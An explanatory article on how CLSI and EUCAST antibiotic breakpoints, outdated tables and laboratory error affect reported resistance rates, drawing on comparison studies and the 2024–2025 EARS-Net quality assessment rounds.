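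A more practical objection is that reassessing dozens of old drugs would take years of volunteers' time. Weinstein and Lewis point out that most differences between susceptible breakpoints amount to one doubling step, which is within the error of the test. That comparison may understate the problem, because even a single step matters a great deal where many isolates have MICs near the breakpoint. Cusack, Ashley and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of CLSI and EUCAST breakpoint discrepancies on reporting of antimicrobial susceptibility*, call the two systems far from harmonised and are concerned with the effect on reported resistance.

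The two bodies have made more progress on methods than on categories. They set up a joint working group on the drug content of disks, and CLSI's *Modification of antimicrobial susceptibility testing methods*, a joint warning, cautions drug developers against altering the reference test merely to obtain lower MICs. A draft on how to evaluate test methods, which EUCAST (2026) opened for public comment from 11 May to 8 June, carries document numbers from both organisations. Kahlmeter finds this natural because disks, growth media and incubation are easier to agree on than policy.

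Surveillance can also avoid the disagreement over clinical breakpoints by counting isolates above the ECOFF, since it does not have to predict whether a patient will recover. *The European Union Summary Report on Antimicrobial Resistance*, which covers bacteria from people, animals and food, defines both clinical breakpoints and ECOFFs. Kahlmeter says that much of Europe's veterinary and food monitoring already uses ECOFFs to separate resistant from non-resistant isolates, which avoids differences between countries and over time. Hospital surveillance could do the same only if laboratories reported more than the S, I or R category.

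## The same bacteria classified by both standards

Researchers can test how much the choice of standard affects reported resistance by classifying a laboratory's existing zone diameters or MICs twice, once with the EUCAST table and once with the CLSI table. Because the measurements are the same both times, any difference in classification comes from the breakpoints. Researchers usually report category agreement, the share of isolates that both tables place in the same category.

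### A year of isolates from Vientiane

Cusack and colleagues compared the two standards using data from Mahosot Hospital in Vientiane, whose laboratory used CLSI's disk method. Their network of laboratories in Thailand, Laos and Cambodia was considering a move to EUCAST. They took the zone diameters from 2017, one isolate per patient for each species, and classified them with both the CLSI and EUCAST 2018 breakpoint tables. The set contained 428 *E. coli*, 208 *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and 78 *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The accompanying table shows eight of the 14 bacterium-drug pairs.

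| Bacterium and drug | Resistant by CLSI | Resistant by EUCAST | Category agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, ceftriaxone | 57.9% | 58.2% | 98.4% |
| *E. coli*, ciprofloxacin | 46.5% | 59.1% | 77.8% |
| *E. coli*, amoxicillin-clavulanate | 19.9% | 52.3% | 64.7% |
| *K. pneumoniae*, ceftriaxone | 31.3% | 31.3% | 98.4% |
| *K. pneumoniae*, ciprofloxacin | 13.9% | 37.5% | 61.5% |
| *K. pneumoniae*, amoxicillin-clavulanate | 22.1% | 35.6% | 85.6% |
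| *P. aeruginosa*, ciprofloxacin | 10.3% | 28.2% | 82.1% |
| *P. aeruginosa*, meropenem | 5.1% | 5.1% | 88.5% |

Agreement was above 95 percent in eight of the 14 pairs. Classifications for gentamicin, ceftriaxone, ampicillin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole differed little between the two standards. All the large disagreements involved ciprofloxacin, amoxicillin-clavulanate, or meropenem in *P. aeruginosa*. For meropenem, nine of 78 *P. aeruginosa* isolates changed from S to I, and the resistance percentage stayed the same.

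The most striking result is for ciprofloxacin in *K. pneumoniae*, where the published percentages let us reconstruct how the isolates were reclassified. EUCAST's breakpoints were stricter at both ends, so no isolate could look more susceptible under EUCAST than under CLSI. Both standards classed 47.6 percent of isolates as susceptible and 13.9 percent as resistant. These add up to 61.5 percent, the total agreement between the standards, so no isolate was intermediate under both. Every isolate that CLSI called intermediate (13.5 percent) was therefore resistant under EUCAST, as were another 10.1 percent, about 21 isolates, that CLSI called susceptible. For those 21 patients, the choice of standard determined whether the report recommended ciprofloxacin or ruled it out.

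Mahosot's laboratory is one of the few in Laos that can supply resistance data, so switching standards there would have distorted the national figures as well as the hospital's. GLASS, which accepts either standard, also includes ciprofloxacin with *E. coli* and with *K. pneumoniae* among its priority combinations.

Cusack and colleagues also searched for earlier studies whose main aim was to compare the two standards. Nineteen of the 20 they found reported significant discrepancies, nearly always with more resistance or less susceptibility under EUCAST. An Indian study of urinary *E. coli* found the opposite for meropenem and imipenem. A study counted if it found a discrepancy in a single drug-bacterium pair, and most tested many, so the count doesn't show how common discrepancies are across pairs. The 2012 review *Does the adoption of EUCAST susceptibility breakpoints affect the selection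 of antimicrobials* concluded that moving to EUCAST would have limited impact for most pairs involving bacteria that cause respiratory infections. The disagreement is concentrated in a few drugs, though doctors prescribe some of them very often.

### One isolate, three tables

Cusack and colleagues used CLSI's 2018 edition, the last before a large revision of the ciprofloxacin breakpoints. It classed *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* and their relatives as susceptible at MICs up to 1 mg/L and resistant from 4 mg/L. EUCAST's limits that year were S ≤ 0.25 and R > 0.5 mg/L. In 2019 CLSI changed its limits to S ≤ 0.25 and R ≥ 1 mg/L, which are equivalent to EUCAST's 2018 limits because the next doubling step above 0.5 is 1.

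In 2018, an isolate with an MIC of 1 mg/L was therefore susceptible by CLSI standards but resistant by EUCAST standards. In 2019, CLSI also classified it as resistant. The table shows how this affects the results of a hypothetical hospital that collects 100 isolates with the same distribution of MICs every year.

| MIC (mg/L) | Isolates each year | CLSI 2018 | EUCAST 2018 or CLSI 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
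| 0.25 or less | 60 | S | S |
| 0.5 | 8 | S | I |
| 1 | 10 | S | R |
| 2 | 6 | I | R |
| 4 or more | 16 | R | R |
| Resistance percentage | | 16% | 32% |

If the hospital replaces its 2018 CLSI table with either of the others, reported resistance doubles from one year to the next without any change in the bacteria. The jump can alter treatment. *Evolution of Antimicrobial Resistance of Uropathogen Escherichia coli in an Emergency Hospital* (Carp, Ghiațău and Popescu, 2026) applies a widely used rule that once local resistance to a drug passes 20 percent, doctors should wait for test results before prescribing it. The change of table alone would put this hospital's reported resistance above 20 percent.

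The rise is false, but if the new breakpoint predicts treatment failure better, 32 percent is the better estimate of resistance for both years, and the hospital's figure for the first year was too low.

### Real and false trends in Zürich

Hombach, Bloemberg and Böttger of the University of Zurich documented such a switch in *Effects of clinical breakpoint changes in CLSI guidelines 2010/2011 and EUCAST guidelines*. They classified 3,713 isolates from January 2010 to May 2011 by applying CLSI's 2009, 2010 and 2011 tables and EUCAST's 2011 tables to the same zone diameters. The percentages below are for resistant isolates.

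| Bacterium and drug | CLSI 2009 | CLSI 2011 | EUCAST 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, ceftriaxone | 9.9% | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| *E. coli*, cefepime | 2.1% | 2.1% | 8.2% |
| *E. coli*, amoxicillin-clavulanate | 6.6% | 6.6% | 23.7% |
| *E. coli*, ciprofloxacin | 27.5% | 27.5% | 28.3% |
| *K. pneumoniae*, ciprofloxacin | 12.0% | 12.0% | 17.5% |
| *P. aeruginosa*, ciprofloxacin | 15.9% | 15.9% | 29.7% |

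For ceftriaxone, CLSI's revision produced the entire rise in resistance and brought the rate level with EUCAST's, so a laboratory that stayed with CLSI would have seen the same increase as one that switched. For amoxicillin-clavulanate, both standards classified 76.3 percent of the *E. coli* as susceptible. Resistance more than tripled only because EUCAST had no intermediate category for the drug and classified the isolates that CLSI called intermediate as resistant.

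The size of a breakpoint change does not reliably predict its effect. In 2009, the susceptible limit for meropenem in *E. coli* was 16 mm under CLSI and 22 mm under EUCAST, yet switching from CLSI to EUCAST lowered the susceptible share only from 99.8 to 99.5 percent, because almost no isolates had zones in between. Ciprofloxacin had one set of breakpoints for the whole family of gut bacteria, but the change hardly affected *E. coli* while raising resistance in *K. pneumoniae* by nearly half. Hombach and colleagues attribute such differences to the species' natural zone sizes. In EUCAST's data, apparently normal *E. coli* have ciprofloxacin zones of 25 to 42 mm, while those of the related *Enterobacter cloacae* start at 20 mm, close to the resistant breakpoint.

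A fixed multiplier therefore cannot convert one country's CLSI figures into EUCAST figures. Switching from CLSI to EUCAST breakpoints multiplied the ciprofloxacin resistance rate in *K. pneumoniae* by about 1.5 in Zürich and by 2.7 in Vientiane. EUCAST had tightened its breakpoint between the two studies, and the Laotian bacteria had a different distribution of inhibition zone diameters. Hombach and colleagues expected larger effects where resistance is more common than in Zürich, and smaller ones in places like Scandinavia.

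The university's laboratory switched to EUCAST on 1 July 2011. In *Change of Antibiotic Susceptibility Testing Guidelines from CLSI to EUCAST*, Wolfensberger, Sax and colleagues (2013) compared the hospital's antibiograms (yearly summaries of susceptibility by species and drug) for the year before the switch (2,540 isolates) and the year after (2,688 isolates). They also reclassified the second year's isolates using the old CLSI table. The middle column below shows these results, which the hospital would have reported if it had not switched.

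| Susceptible isolates | Year before, CLSI 2009 | Year after, CLSI 2009 | Year after, EUCAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, cefepime | 97.1% | 95.8% | 93.1% |
| *P. aeruginosa*, meropenem | 79.7% | 88.1% | 78.3% |
| *E. coli*, amoxicillin-clavulanate | 81.3% | 85.3% | 87.9% |
| *E. coli*, ceftriaxone | 87.8% | 92.7% | 92.5% |
| *S. aureus*, cefoxitin | 96.7% | 94.4% | 94.4% |

Most bacterium-antibiotic pairs showed no difference between the years, whichever breakpoints were applied. The fall in cefepime susceptibility was largely an artefact of the switch to EUCAST, which more than doubled a drop that was small enough under the old breakpoints to be chance. The meropenem result is more troubling. Susceptibility in *P. aeruginosa* showed a real improvement of about eight percentage points, but the stricter EUCAST breakpoint cancelled it, so the hospital's published figures looked flat. A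 reader who knew about the switch might have suspected a false rise in resistance, but would have had no reason to look for a real fall behind an unchanged figure. The changes for ceftriaxone and cefoxitin were real and appeared under both standards.

Amoxicillin-clavulanate resistance was lower under EUCAST here, although the same laboratory's earlier figures show far more resistance under EUCAST. The difference lies in how the researchers counted the intermediate category (I). Wolfensberger and colleagues grouped it with resistant (R), and EUCAST's susceptible limit for this drug was 1 mm more lenient than CLSI's. In Cork, O'Halloran, Walsh and colleagues tested 100 *E. coli* from urine by both methods and found the same reversal (*Assessment of the comparability of CLSI, EUCAST and Stokes antimicrobial susceptibility profiles*, 2018). When they counted only R, resistance was 21 percent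 by EUCAST and 11 percent by CLSI. Adding I raised the CLSI figure to 29 percent and left the EUCAST figure unchanged.

### When the tests themselves differ

In the studies from Laos and Zürich, researchers measured each isolate once and classified the result by both standards. This works only if both standards use the same test. Both groups had to leave out ceftazidime, because EUCAST's disk contains less of the drug than CLSI's, and the Zürich group also left out cefotaxime and piperacillin-tazobactam. Their agreement figures therefore omit several of the most important hospital antibiotics.

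For amoxicillin-clavulanate, the two standards also differ in the reference broth test. Clavulanate blocks many beta-lactamases, the enzymes bacteria use to destroy penicillins such as amoxicillin. CLSI keeps amoxicillin and clavulanate in a two-to-one ratio, so a well with 16 mg/L of amoxicillin also contains 8 mg/L of clavulanate. EUCAST puts 2 mg/L of clavulanate in every well. At that amoxicillin concentration, the CLSI well contains four times as much clavulanate, so an isolate that makes a lot of beta-lactamase may stop growing in the CLSI test but continue to grow in the EUCAST test.

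A hospital laboratory in Brussels, which switched from CLSI to EUCAST in 2014, reported more than 90 percent of *E. coli* from blood as susceptible to amoxicillin/clavulanic acid in 2005 but only 57 percent by 2018. To measure the effect of the switch, the laboratory's Vanstokstraeten, Belasri and colleagues thawed 237 isolates from 1985 to 2018 and tested each one by both standards, in *A comparison of E. coli susceptibility for amoxicillin/clavulanic acid according to EUCAST* (2021).

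The two tests gave the same MIC for 130 of the 237 isolates. The results were one doubling step apart for 64 isolates, two steps for 38 and three steps for five. The EUCAST test gave the higher MIC for 93 of the 107 isolates with different MICs. When each test's results were interpreted with the same body's breakpoints, 92 isolates (39 percent) were resistant by EUCAST, while 19 (8 percent) were resistant and 41 intermediate by CLSI. Thirty-two isolates were resistant by EUCAST but susceptible by CLSI.

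The researchers sequenced the genomes of 233 isolates and looked for acquired beta-lactamase genes to see which test agreed better with the genetic evidence. Of the 31 sequenced isolates that were susceptible by CLSI and resistant by EUCAST, 29 carried at least one such gene. These genes were present in 43 percent of all isolates classed as susceptible by CLSI and 31 percent of those classed as susceptible by EUCAST. The EUCAST test is therefore better at detecting bacteria with acquired beta-lactamases. It is less certain that it better predicts a cure, because clavulanate is meant to block ordinary penicillinases, and a bacterium can carry a gene for one and still respond to the combination. The study had no patient outcomes, although Vanstokstraeten and colleagues cite earlier work in which EUCAST's MICs seemed to predict treatment failure better.

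Retesting every isolate by the same method removed most of the apparent decline. By EUCAST, 63 percent of the isolates from 1985 to 2010 were susceptible, compared with 58 percent of those from 2015 and 2018. By CLSI, the shares were 75 and 74 percent. Neither change was statistically significant, though with only 101 recent isolates the study could have missed a modest one. The switch cannot account for the whole fall from 90 percent, because only 75 percent of the older isolates were susceptible even by CLSI. Either the laboratory's routine method had classified too many isolates as susceptible in earlier years, or the stored older isolates were not typical.

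### What letters lose

If the invented hospital above kept its ciprofloxacin MICs, its staff can reclassify the old isolates with the new table and find 32 percent resistance in both years. If it kept only the letters, it has 16 R, six I and 78 S. The six intermediate isolates had MICs of 2 mg/L and would all be resistant today. Any of the 78 susceptible isolates might have had an MIC of 1 mg/L, which is now resistant, or much less. Resistance by the new table could therefore be anywhere from 22 to 100 percent, and no calculation can narrow that range.

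Category letters also cause problems when a committee deliberately moves a whole species into another category. According to *Analysis and Presentation of Cumulative Antimicrobial Susceptibility Test Data*, Germany's national committee lowered the susceptible breakpoint for ampicillin in *E. coli* from 8 to 0.5 mg/L in 2014 so that ordinary isolates would be reported as intermediate and doctors would use a higher dose. In an archive that had merged I and R into "non-susceptible", ampicillin susceptibility would appear to fall sharply that year.

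Stored MICs cannot always be reinterpreted under a different standard. Carp and colleagues studied a Bucharest military hospital that interpreted its results by CLSI until 2021 and by EUCAST from 2022. Reported resistance to fosfomycin, a drug for bladder infections, rose in urinary *E. coli* from 0.4 percent in 2021 to 8.9 percent in 2022. CLSI's susceptible limit was 64 mg/L and EUCAST's was 8 mg/L. The lowest fosfomycin concentration on the hospital's automated panel was 64 mg/L, so an isolate that failed to grow there could have had an MIC of 64 mg/L or anything lower. Such an isolate was susceptible under CLSI, but the hospital could not classify it under EUCAST from the stored MIC. An isolate that grew at 64 mg/L was resistant under EUCAST. The share of isolates with a usable fosfomycin result fell from 87 percent in 2019–2021 to 24 percent in 2022–2023, and resistant isolates were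 more likely to stay in the count.

Keeping frozen isolates avoids both problems, as the Brussels study shows, but someone has to store the bacteria for decades and pay to test them again. For routine surveillance, the realistic minimum is to record zone diameters, or MICs from a panel with enough low concentrations.

### Laboratories that keep the old table

The comparisons so far assume that laboratories use the current edition of their standard, but many do not. CLSI lowered its carbapenem breakpoints for *E. coli* and related bacteria in 2010. In a national survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), 1,063 hospitals, or 23 percent, were still using the older criteria in 2016, according to *The Practical Problem With Carbapenem Testing and Reporting Accurate Bacterial Susceptibilities*. In a Californian survey, 28 percent of laboratories were using outdated breakpoints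 five years after a revision. Those that had updated took an average of 3.4 years.

In *Breakpoint beware*, Yarbrough, Wallace and colleagues (2019) estimated the effect such a delay would have had at their hospital in St. Louis. They classified 10,183 isolates of *E. coli* and its relatives from 2017 by their inhibition zones, using CLSI's 2009 and 2019 tables. For meropenem, the two tables agreed on 99.8 percent of isolates. But of the 29 isolates that were resistant by the 2019 table, the 2009 table classed 13 as susceptible. With the 2009 table, the laboratory would have missed 12 isolates that made carbapenemases, half of all the carbapenemase producers it found that year. These enzymes destroy carbapenems, and they matter beyond the individual patient because bacteria can pass the genes for them to one another.

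Category agreement was so high because nearly all the isolates were plainly susceptible, and any reasonable breakpoint would have classed them correctly. When Yarbrough and colleagues repeated the comparison on 342 isolates from the United States and Pakistan that were not susceptible to meropenem, agreement fell to 43 percent. They note that agreement on the hospital's ordinary isolates would easily meet the FDA's requirement of about 90 percent for test devices. An agreement figure means little unless the mix of bacteria tested is also known, and where resistance is rare, disagreements among resistant isolates should be counted separately.

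Old breakpoint tables also distort national statistics. American hospitals send results to the CDC's National Healthcare Safety Network with their laboratories' own interpretations. *Uptake of Revised CLSI Breakpoints and Potential Impact among Hospitals* (Nkwata, England and colleagues, 2024) examined 741 hospitals that reported in 2022. Depending on the bacterium and drug, between 75 and 93 percent had adopted CLSI revisions published from 2010 to 2019. Hospitals using the revised breakpoints classified 14.9 percent of *P. aeruginosa* isolates as not susceptible to carbapenems, compared with 10.1 percent at the other hospitals. This comparison is weaker than the one from St. Louis because the isolates came from different patients, and hospitals that update promptly may also treat sicker people. Nkwata and colleagues want hospitals to submit the original MICs so that analysts can apply the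 same breakpoints to every hospital's results.

*Impact of Outdated Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) Breakpoint Implementation* (Goyal, Gangar and colleagues, 2026) attributes the delays to automated systems whose built-in breakpoints users cannot change, late software updates from vendors, too little training and the price of CLSI's annual documents, although the main tables are now free to read online. WHONET, WHO's free software for laboratory data, can update CLSI breakpoints automatically, but many laboratories have not heard of it. In the United States, a laboratory may validate a new breakpoint itself if its panel already includes the right concentrations, but an FDA-cleared test is preferred, according to *Evaluation of MicroScan and VITEK 2 systems for susceptibility testing of Enterobacterales*.

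Recent revisions continue to cause this problem. Goyal and colleagues reinterpreted inhibition zones from a Delhi hospital using the CLSI tables from before and after the 2023 and 2024 changes. Of 529 *P. aeruginosa* isolates, 326 were susceptible to tobramycin by the 2022 table and 240 by the 2023 table. The other 86 became intermediate, and the number of resistant isolates stayed at 189. Surveillance that counts only resistant isolates would have shown no change, although the susceptible share fell from 62 to 45 percent.

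### How far the standards have converged

Comparisons using recent tables show much closer agreement than the Laos study did. In Bucharest, the switch to EUCAST greatly changed the results for fosfomycin but had little effect on those for the other drugs. Fluoroquinolone resistance was 27.9 percent in the last year of CLSI and 25.4 percent in the first year of EUCAST. Carp and colleagues checked the tables and found that the two standards now had the same resistant breakpoints for fluoroquinolones and several other drug groups. For cephalexin, CLSI and EUCAST agreed on 84 of the 100 Cork isolates under the 2011 tables and on all 100 under the 2015 tables, after both bodies had revised their breakpoints.

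Retnowati, Sugiharto and Harjanti (2026), in *Prevalence and patterns of antimicrobial resistance in Escherichia coli*, used both standards' 2025 tables to classify the MICs of 390 *E. coli* isolates that Indonesia's veterinary laboratories had collected from healthy broiler chickens. After merging I with R, they found agreement of 98 to 100 percent for ampicillin, cefotaxime, ceftazidime, gentamicin, trimethoprim, amikacin and tigecycline. The exceptions were ciprofloxacin at 86 percent and colistin at 3 percent.

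CLSI and EUCAST now have the same ciprofloxacin breakpoints for *E. coli*, so a correct reading would give full agreement. Retnowati and colleagues found less because they treated EUCAST as having only S and R, and 52 of the 60 isolates that CLSI called intermediate ended up as susceptible under EUCAST. The colistin figure reflects a real difference in labels. CLSI has no susceptible category for colistin, so 380 isolates were I by CLSI and S by EUCAST. Both standards classed ten isolates as resistant, so the resistance percentage was 2.6 percent under either, despite almost no category agreement.

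Merging the categories hid a difference for ceftazidime. Agreement was 98 percent, but the study reports no resistant isolates by CLSI and 110 by EUCAST, because 102 isolates were intermediate by CLSI. The test panel may explain part of this. Its highest ceftazidime concentration was 8 mg/L, which is CLSI's intermediate value, so the laboratory may have recorded isolates that grew in every well as intermediate when their MICs were higher.

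The two standards still differ in their newest tables and on newer drugs. In *Whole-genome characterization of seven multidrug-resistant Neisseria gonorrhoeae isolates*, six of seven gonorrhoea isolates from Beijing had matching ceftriaxone results by EUCAST's version 16 and CLSI's 36th edition. The seventh, with an MIC of 0.25 mg/L, was non-susceptible by EUCAST and intermediate by CLSI. The standards differ more on cefiderocol, a recent drug for highly resistant infections. An *E. coli* isolate with an MIC of 4 mg/L is resistant under EUCAST and susceptible under CLSI. The choice of standard also affects how reliable the cefiderocol disk test looks. In *Interpretive agreement of susceptibility between broth microdilution and disk diffusion methods*, disk and broth results for *E. coli* fell in the same category 95.5 percent of the time by CLSI's criteria and 87.5 percent by EUCAST's.

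## The same bacteria sent to many laboratories

The studies from Laos and Zürich each relied on one laboratory's measurements. A European resistance figure combines measurements from hundreds of laboratories, which buy different agar, own different machines and train their staff differently. External quality assessment (EQA) measures how much these differences affect results by having every laboratory test the same bacteria by the same standard.

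### How a round works

Laboratories that supply data to EARS-Net can join a regular EQA. The National Food Institute at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) coordinates it with advice from ECDC, and the European Commission has funded it since 2025, according to the institute's *EARS-Net EQA*. The Danish accreditation body DANAK has accredited the institute to run EQAs.

The organisers choose six strains and sometimes reuse ones that laboratories have found hard. *External quality assessment (EQA) of the performance of laboratories* (Helwigh and Rebelo, 2025) describes the 2024 round, which reused an *E. coli* strain that had produced the most wrong answers in both 2022 and 2023, and a *K. pneumoniae* strain that laboratories had also found hard in 2023.

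To establish the right answers, DTU measures each strain's MICs or inhibition zones. Two other reference laboratories, EUCAST's own in Sweden and one at the Doherty Institute in Australia, then test the strain again. The organisers compare the agreed results with the strain's genome to look for genes or mutations that would explain the resistance. They convert each MIC or zone into S, I or R with that year's EUCAST table. After preparing the swabs for shipping, they test them again to confirm that each holds the right strain.

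Each laboratory receives six swabs, each with a pure culture of one strain. It has to treat them as samples from bloodstream infections, identify the species, and test each strain against the drugs with its usual method. The staff know that this is an exercise, but they do not know the species or the expected results. A laboratory can leave out drugs that it does not normally test. If it gets the species wrong, the organisers ignore its other results for that strain.

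Reporting S or I for a resistant strain is a false susceptible result, which microbiologists call a "very major error" because a patient could receive a drug that does not work. Reporting R for a strain that is S or I is false resistance, or a "major error". The points also depend on the difficulty of the result. The organisers class a result as difficult if one doubling step would change its category, if it falls in EUCAST's area of technical uncertainty, or if EUCAST has recently changed the breakpoint.

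| | Correct category | False resistance | False susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy result | +1 | −3 | −4 |
| Difficult result | +4 | 0 | −1 |

A laboratory that misses an easy result probably has a fault, but one that misses a difficult result may only have been unlucky. A laboratory that confuses S with I loses a point if the result is easy but still earns two if it is difficult. The published percentages of correct answers include these confusions, so exact agreement is somewhat lower.

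Afterwards, each laboratory can download its own evaluation, and a national coordinator receives the evaluations for the whole country. The certificate records only that a laboratory took part. In 2024, a laboratory earned one by submitting interpretations for all six strains, regardless of how many were correct.

### The reference method and its margin of error

The organisers can state an expected MIC only because reference laboratories follow the same procedure for the broth microdilution test described earlier. The International Organization for Standardization publishes this procedure as ISO 20776, which specifies the broth, the concentration of bacteria in each well (about 500,000 per millilitre), the temperature and the incubation time. A second part of the standard explains how to compare a commercial test with the reference method.

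Culture collections supply the same control strains to laboratories worldwide. The workshop slides *How to use Quality control to increase AST quality in your lab* (Rantakokko-Jalava, Holmgaard and Haugan, 2026) recommend two of them for cefiderocol, *E. coli* ATCC 25922 and *P. aeruginosa* ATCC 27853. Standards bodies publish the range of results each control strain should give. For gentamicin and ATCC 25922, the range is 0.25 to 1 mg/L, one doubling step either side of 0.5 mg/L. A result outside the range points to a problem with the broth, the drug or the technique. But ATCC 25922 is susceptible to most drugs that laboratories test on it, so a result within range is stronger evidence of accuracy at low MICs than at high ones.

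Microbiologists accept an error of one doubling step in either direction as normal for the method. An error of that size is harmless if the MIC is far from a breakpoint, but the *E. coli* strain in the 2024 round had an expected amikacin MIC of 8 mg/L, which is EUCAST's breakpoint (S ≤ 8, R > 8).

| MIC that the laboratory reads (mg/L) | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | S | S | R |

All three readings are within the accepted error. If repeat tests gave 8 mg/L half the time and 4 and 16 mg/L a quarter of the time each, one competent laboratory in four would report this strain as resistant. None would report a strain with a true MIC of 4 mg/L as resistant, because a reading one step higher, at 8 mg/L, is still susceptible.

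In surveillance data, such errors cancel only if about as many isolates lie just below the breakpoint as just above it. Suppose a hospital has 100 isolates, of which 80 have MICs of 4 mg/L or less, 12 have 8 mg/L, four have 16 mg/L and four have higher values. The last two groups, eight isolates in all, are resistant. With the error rates above, three of the 12 isolates at 8 mg/L would become R and one of the four at 16 mg/L would become S. The hospital would report 10 percent resistance instead of 8 every year, because collecting more isolates of the same kind does not remove the bias.

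### Which results failed in 2024

DTU sent the 2024 strains to 980 laboratories in all 30 EARS-Net countries, and 912 returned results. They identified the species correctly 99.2 percent of the time. Two laboratories named the wrong species for every strain they submitted, which looks more like swapped samples than separate mistakes. Helwigh and Rebelo evaluated 54,044 interpretations, of which 91.7 percent were correct.

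| Strain | Correct | False resistance | False susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Enterococcus faecium* | 98.1% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| *Acinetobacter baumannii* | 96.1% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| *S. aureus* | 95.1% | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| *K. pneumoniae* | 94.2% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| *E. coli* | 90.5% | 5.6% | 3.9% |
| *P. aeruginosa* | 80.9% | 5.9% | 13.2% |

The errors were concentrated in a few tests. Of the 71 combinations of strain and drug, 53 had at least 95 percent correct answers and four more had over 90 percent. The table below lists eight of the remaining 14 and compares each expected MIC with the resistant breakpoint.

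| Strain and drug | Expected MIC (mg/L) | Resistant if above | Expected category | Correct | Could one doubling step explain the error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *P. aeruginosa*, ceftazidime | over 8 | 8 | R | 6.2% | Possibly |
| *P. aeruginosa*, piperacillin | 128 | 16 | R | 22.9% | No |
| *E. coli*, amikacin | 8 | 8 | S | 34.0% | Yes |
| *E. coli*, piperacillin-tazobactam | 16 | 8 | R | 39.9% | Yes |
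| *P. aeruginosa*, meropenem | 8 | 8 | I | 61.8% | Yes |
| *K. pneumoniae*, amikacin | 4 | 8 | S | 71.5% | No |
| *S. aureus*, oxacillin | 8 | 2 | R | 72.8% | No |
| *A. baumannii*, tobramycin | 8 | 4 | R | 80.4% | Yes |

Helwigh and Rebelo attribute many of the failures to normal test variation, which explains some of the wrong answers in the "yes" rows but not why there were so many. If the *E. coli* strain's true amikacin MIC is 8 mg/L and laboratories are as likely to read too high as too low, no more than half should report R, but 66 percent did. Either the laboratories' routine methods tend to give higher values than the reference method, or the strain is slightly more resistant than its expected MIC suggests.

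The history of this strain makes the second explanation plausible. DTU had sent out the same strain in 2022, with different expected categories for amikacin and piperacillin-tazobactam. EUCAST has no I category for this species with either drug, so the expected answers in 2022 must have been R for amikacin and S for piperacillin-tazobactam, the reverse of those in 2024. A laboratory that gave the same answers in both years would therefore have been wrong on each drug in one of them. Even the reference category is uncertain for a strain this close to a breakpoint.

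In *P. aeruginosa*, the expected piperacillin MIC of 128 mg/L is three doubling steps above the breakpoint, so a one-step error cannot explain why 77 percent of laboratories did not report resistance. The ceftazidime result is harder to judge. Nearly 94 percent of laboratories disagreed with the reference laboratories, and the genome cannot be used as an independent check because DTU found no gene or mutation that would explain resistance to either drug. Helwigh and Rebelo note that the databases of resistance mechanisms for this group of bacteria are incomplete. The expected ceftazidime result may still be right, but it rests on growth tests alone, and an EQA has no patient outcomes to compare it with.

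Laboratory practice is a likelier explanation for other failures. The *S. aureus* strain was unusual in being resistant to oxacillin but susceptible to cefoxitin, a drug that laboratories use to screen for oxacillin resistance. Some laboratories may have tested only cefoxitin and assumed the same result for oxacillin, and others may have overlooked the special conditions that the oxacillin broth test needs. EUCAST recommends the disk test for cefoxitin, and laboratories that used it were right 95.2 percent of the time, compared with 86.6 percent for all methods. Helwigh and Rebelo suspect that the amikacin failures in *K. pneumoniae* came from differences in test materials, such as the mineral content of the agar.

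No type of test was clearly best overall. Automated systems were right 91.5 percent of the time, disks 91.9 percent, and MIC methods such as broth microdilution 92.1 percent. The gradient test, a plastic strip that releases a range of concentrations into the agar, was right only 61.5 percent of the time on *P. aeruginosa*. Every country had more than 90 percent of answers correct except Cyprus and Latvia, which had between 85 and 90 percent. Differences in laboratory accuracy are therefore unlikely to explain large gaps in resistance between countries, at least for drugs whose results seldom fall near a breakpoint.

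Helwigh and Rebelo found no systematic over- or underestimation of resistance, because false resistance (4.1 percent) and false susceptibility (4.2 percent) were about equally common. The errors balanced only across all the drugs combined. Every error for amikacin in *E. coli* overestimated resistance, while every error for piperacillin-tazobactam underestimated it. Surveillance systems publish a figure for each drug or group of drugs, and errors in one figure do not correct errors in another.

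### The 2025 round

The share of correct interpretations rose to 94.4 percent in 2025, according to ECDC's *‘Summary report on EARS-Net EQA 2025’ published* (2026). The round covered every EU/EEA country except Liechtenstein, 29 in all, and 895 of 977 laboratories returned results. Of their 56,924 interpretations, 2.6 percent were falsely resistant and 3.0 percent falsely susceptible. The rise is weak evidence of better testing, because DTU used different strains and replaced the troublesome *P. aeruginosa*. Repeated strains allow a fairer comparison. Laboratories improved only slightly between 2023 and 2024 on the two strains used in both years, although they had received the correct answers in between.

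Italy's results give more detail on where the 2025 errors came from. In the Italian summary, *External Quality Assessment (EQA) of laboratories*, Helwigh and Rebelo (2025) report that 199 Italian laboratories gave 93.2 percent correct answers. The rules required the current EUCAST table, but 32 laboratories used another version, in most cases the previous year's. Automated systems produced 80 percent of the Italian results. The Nordic countries, where laboratories rely much more on disks, did slightly better, from 94.3 percent correct in Finland to 97.4 percent in Denmark, but only four laboratories took part in Denmark and one in Iceland.

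The most worrying Italian errors concerned an *E. coli* strain that makes two carbapenemases. For this strain, 13.3 percent of Italian results for meropenem and 9.9 percent for imipenem were falsely susceptible. Normal variation cannot account for these errors, because all the strain's expected results were at least two doubling steps, or 4 mm, from a breakpoint. Some Nordic laboratories made the same mistakes.

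Reference laboratories might catch such errors, since hospitals send them unusual isolates. DTU asked participants whether they would have sent each strain to one. In Italy, there were 330 cases in which a laboratory reported one or more false susceptible results for a strain, and the laboratory intended to send the strain on in only 54 of them.

In one test, the result scored as wrong was probably more useful than the expected one. The 2025 *K. pneumoniae* strain makes the carbapenemase NDM and had an expected meropenem MIC of 16 mg/L, which is resistant. With vaborbactam added, which blocks some other carbapenemases, the expected MIC was 8 mg/L, exactly at the breakpoint and therefore S. In Italy, 87.4 percent of results were R, which the scoring counted as false resistance. Rantakokko-Jalava and colleagues point out that vaborbactam is not supposed to help against bacteria with NDM. The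 two expected MICs are also only one step apart, so the difference could be test variation rather than an effect of the drug. A doctor who received the expected S might have chosen the combination for a patient it was unlikely to help.

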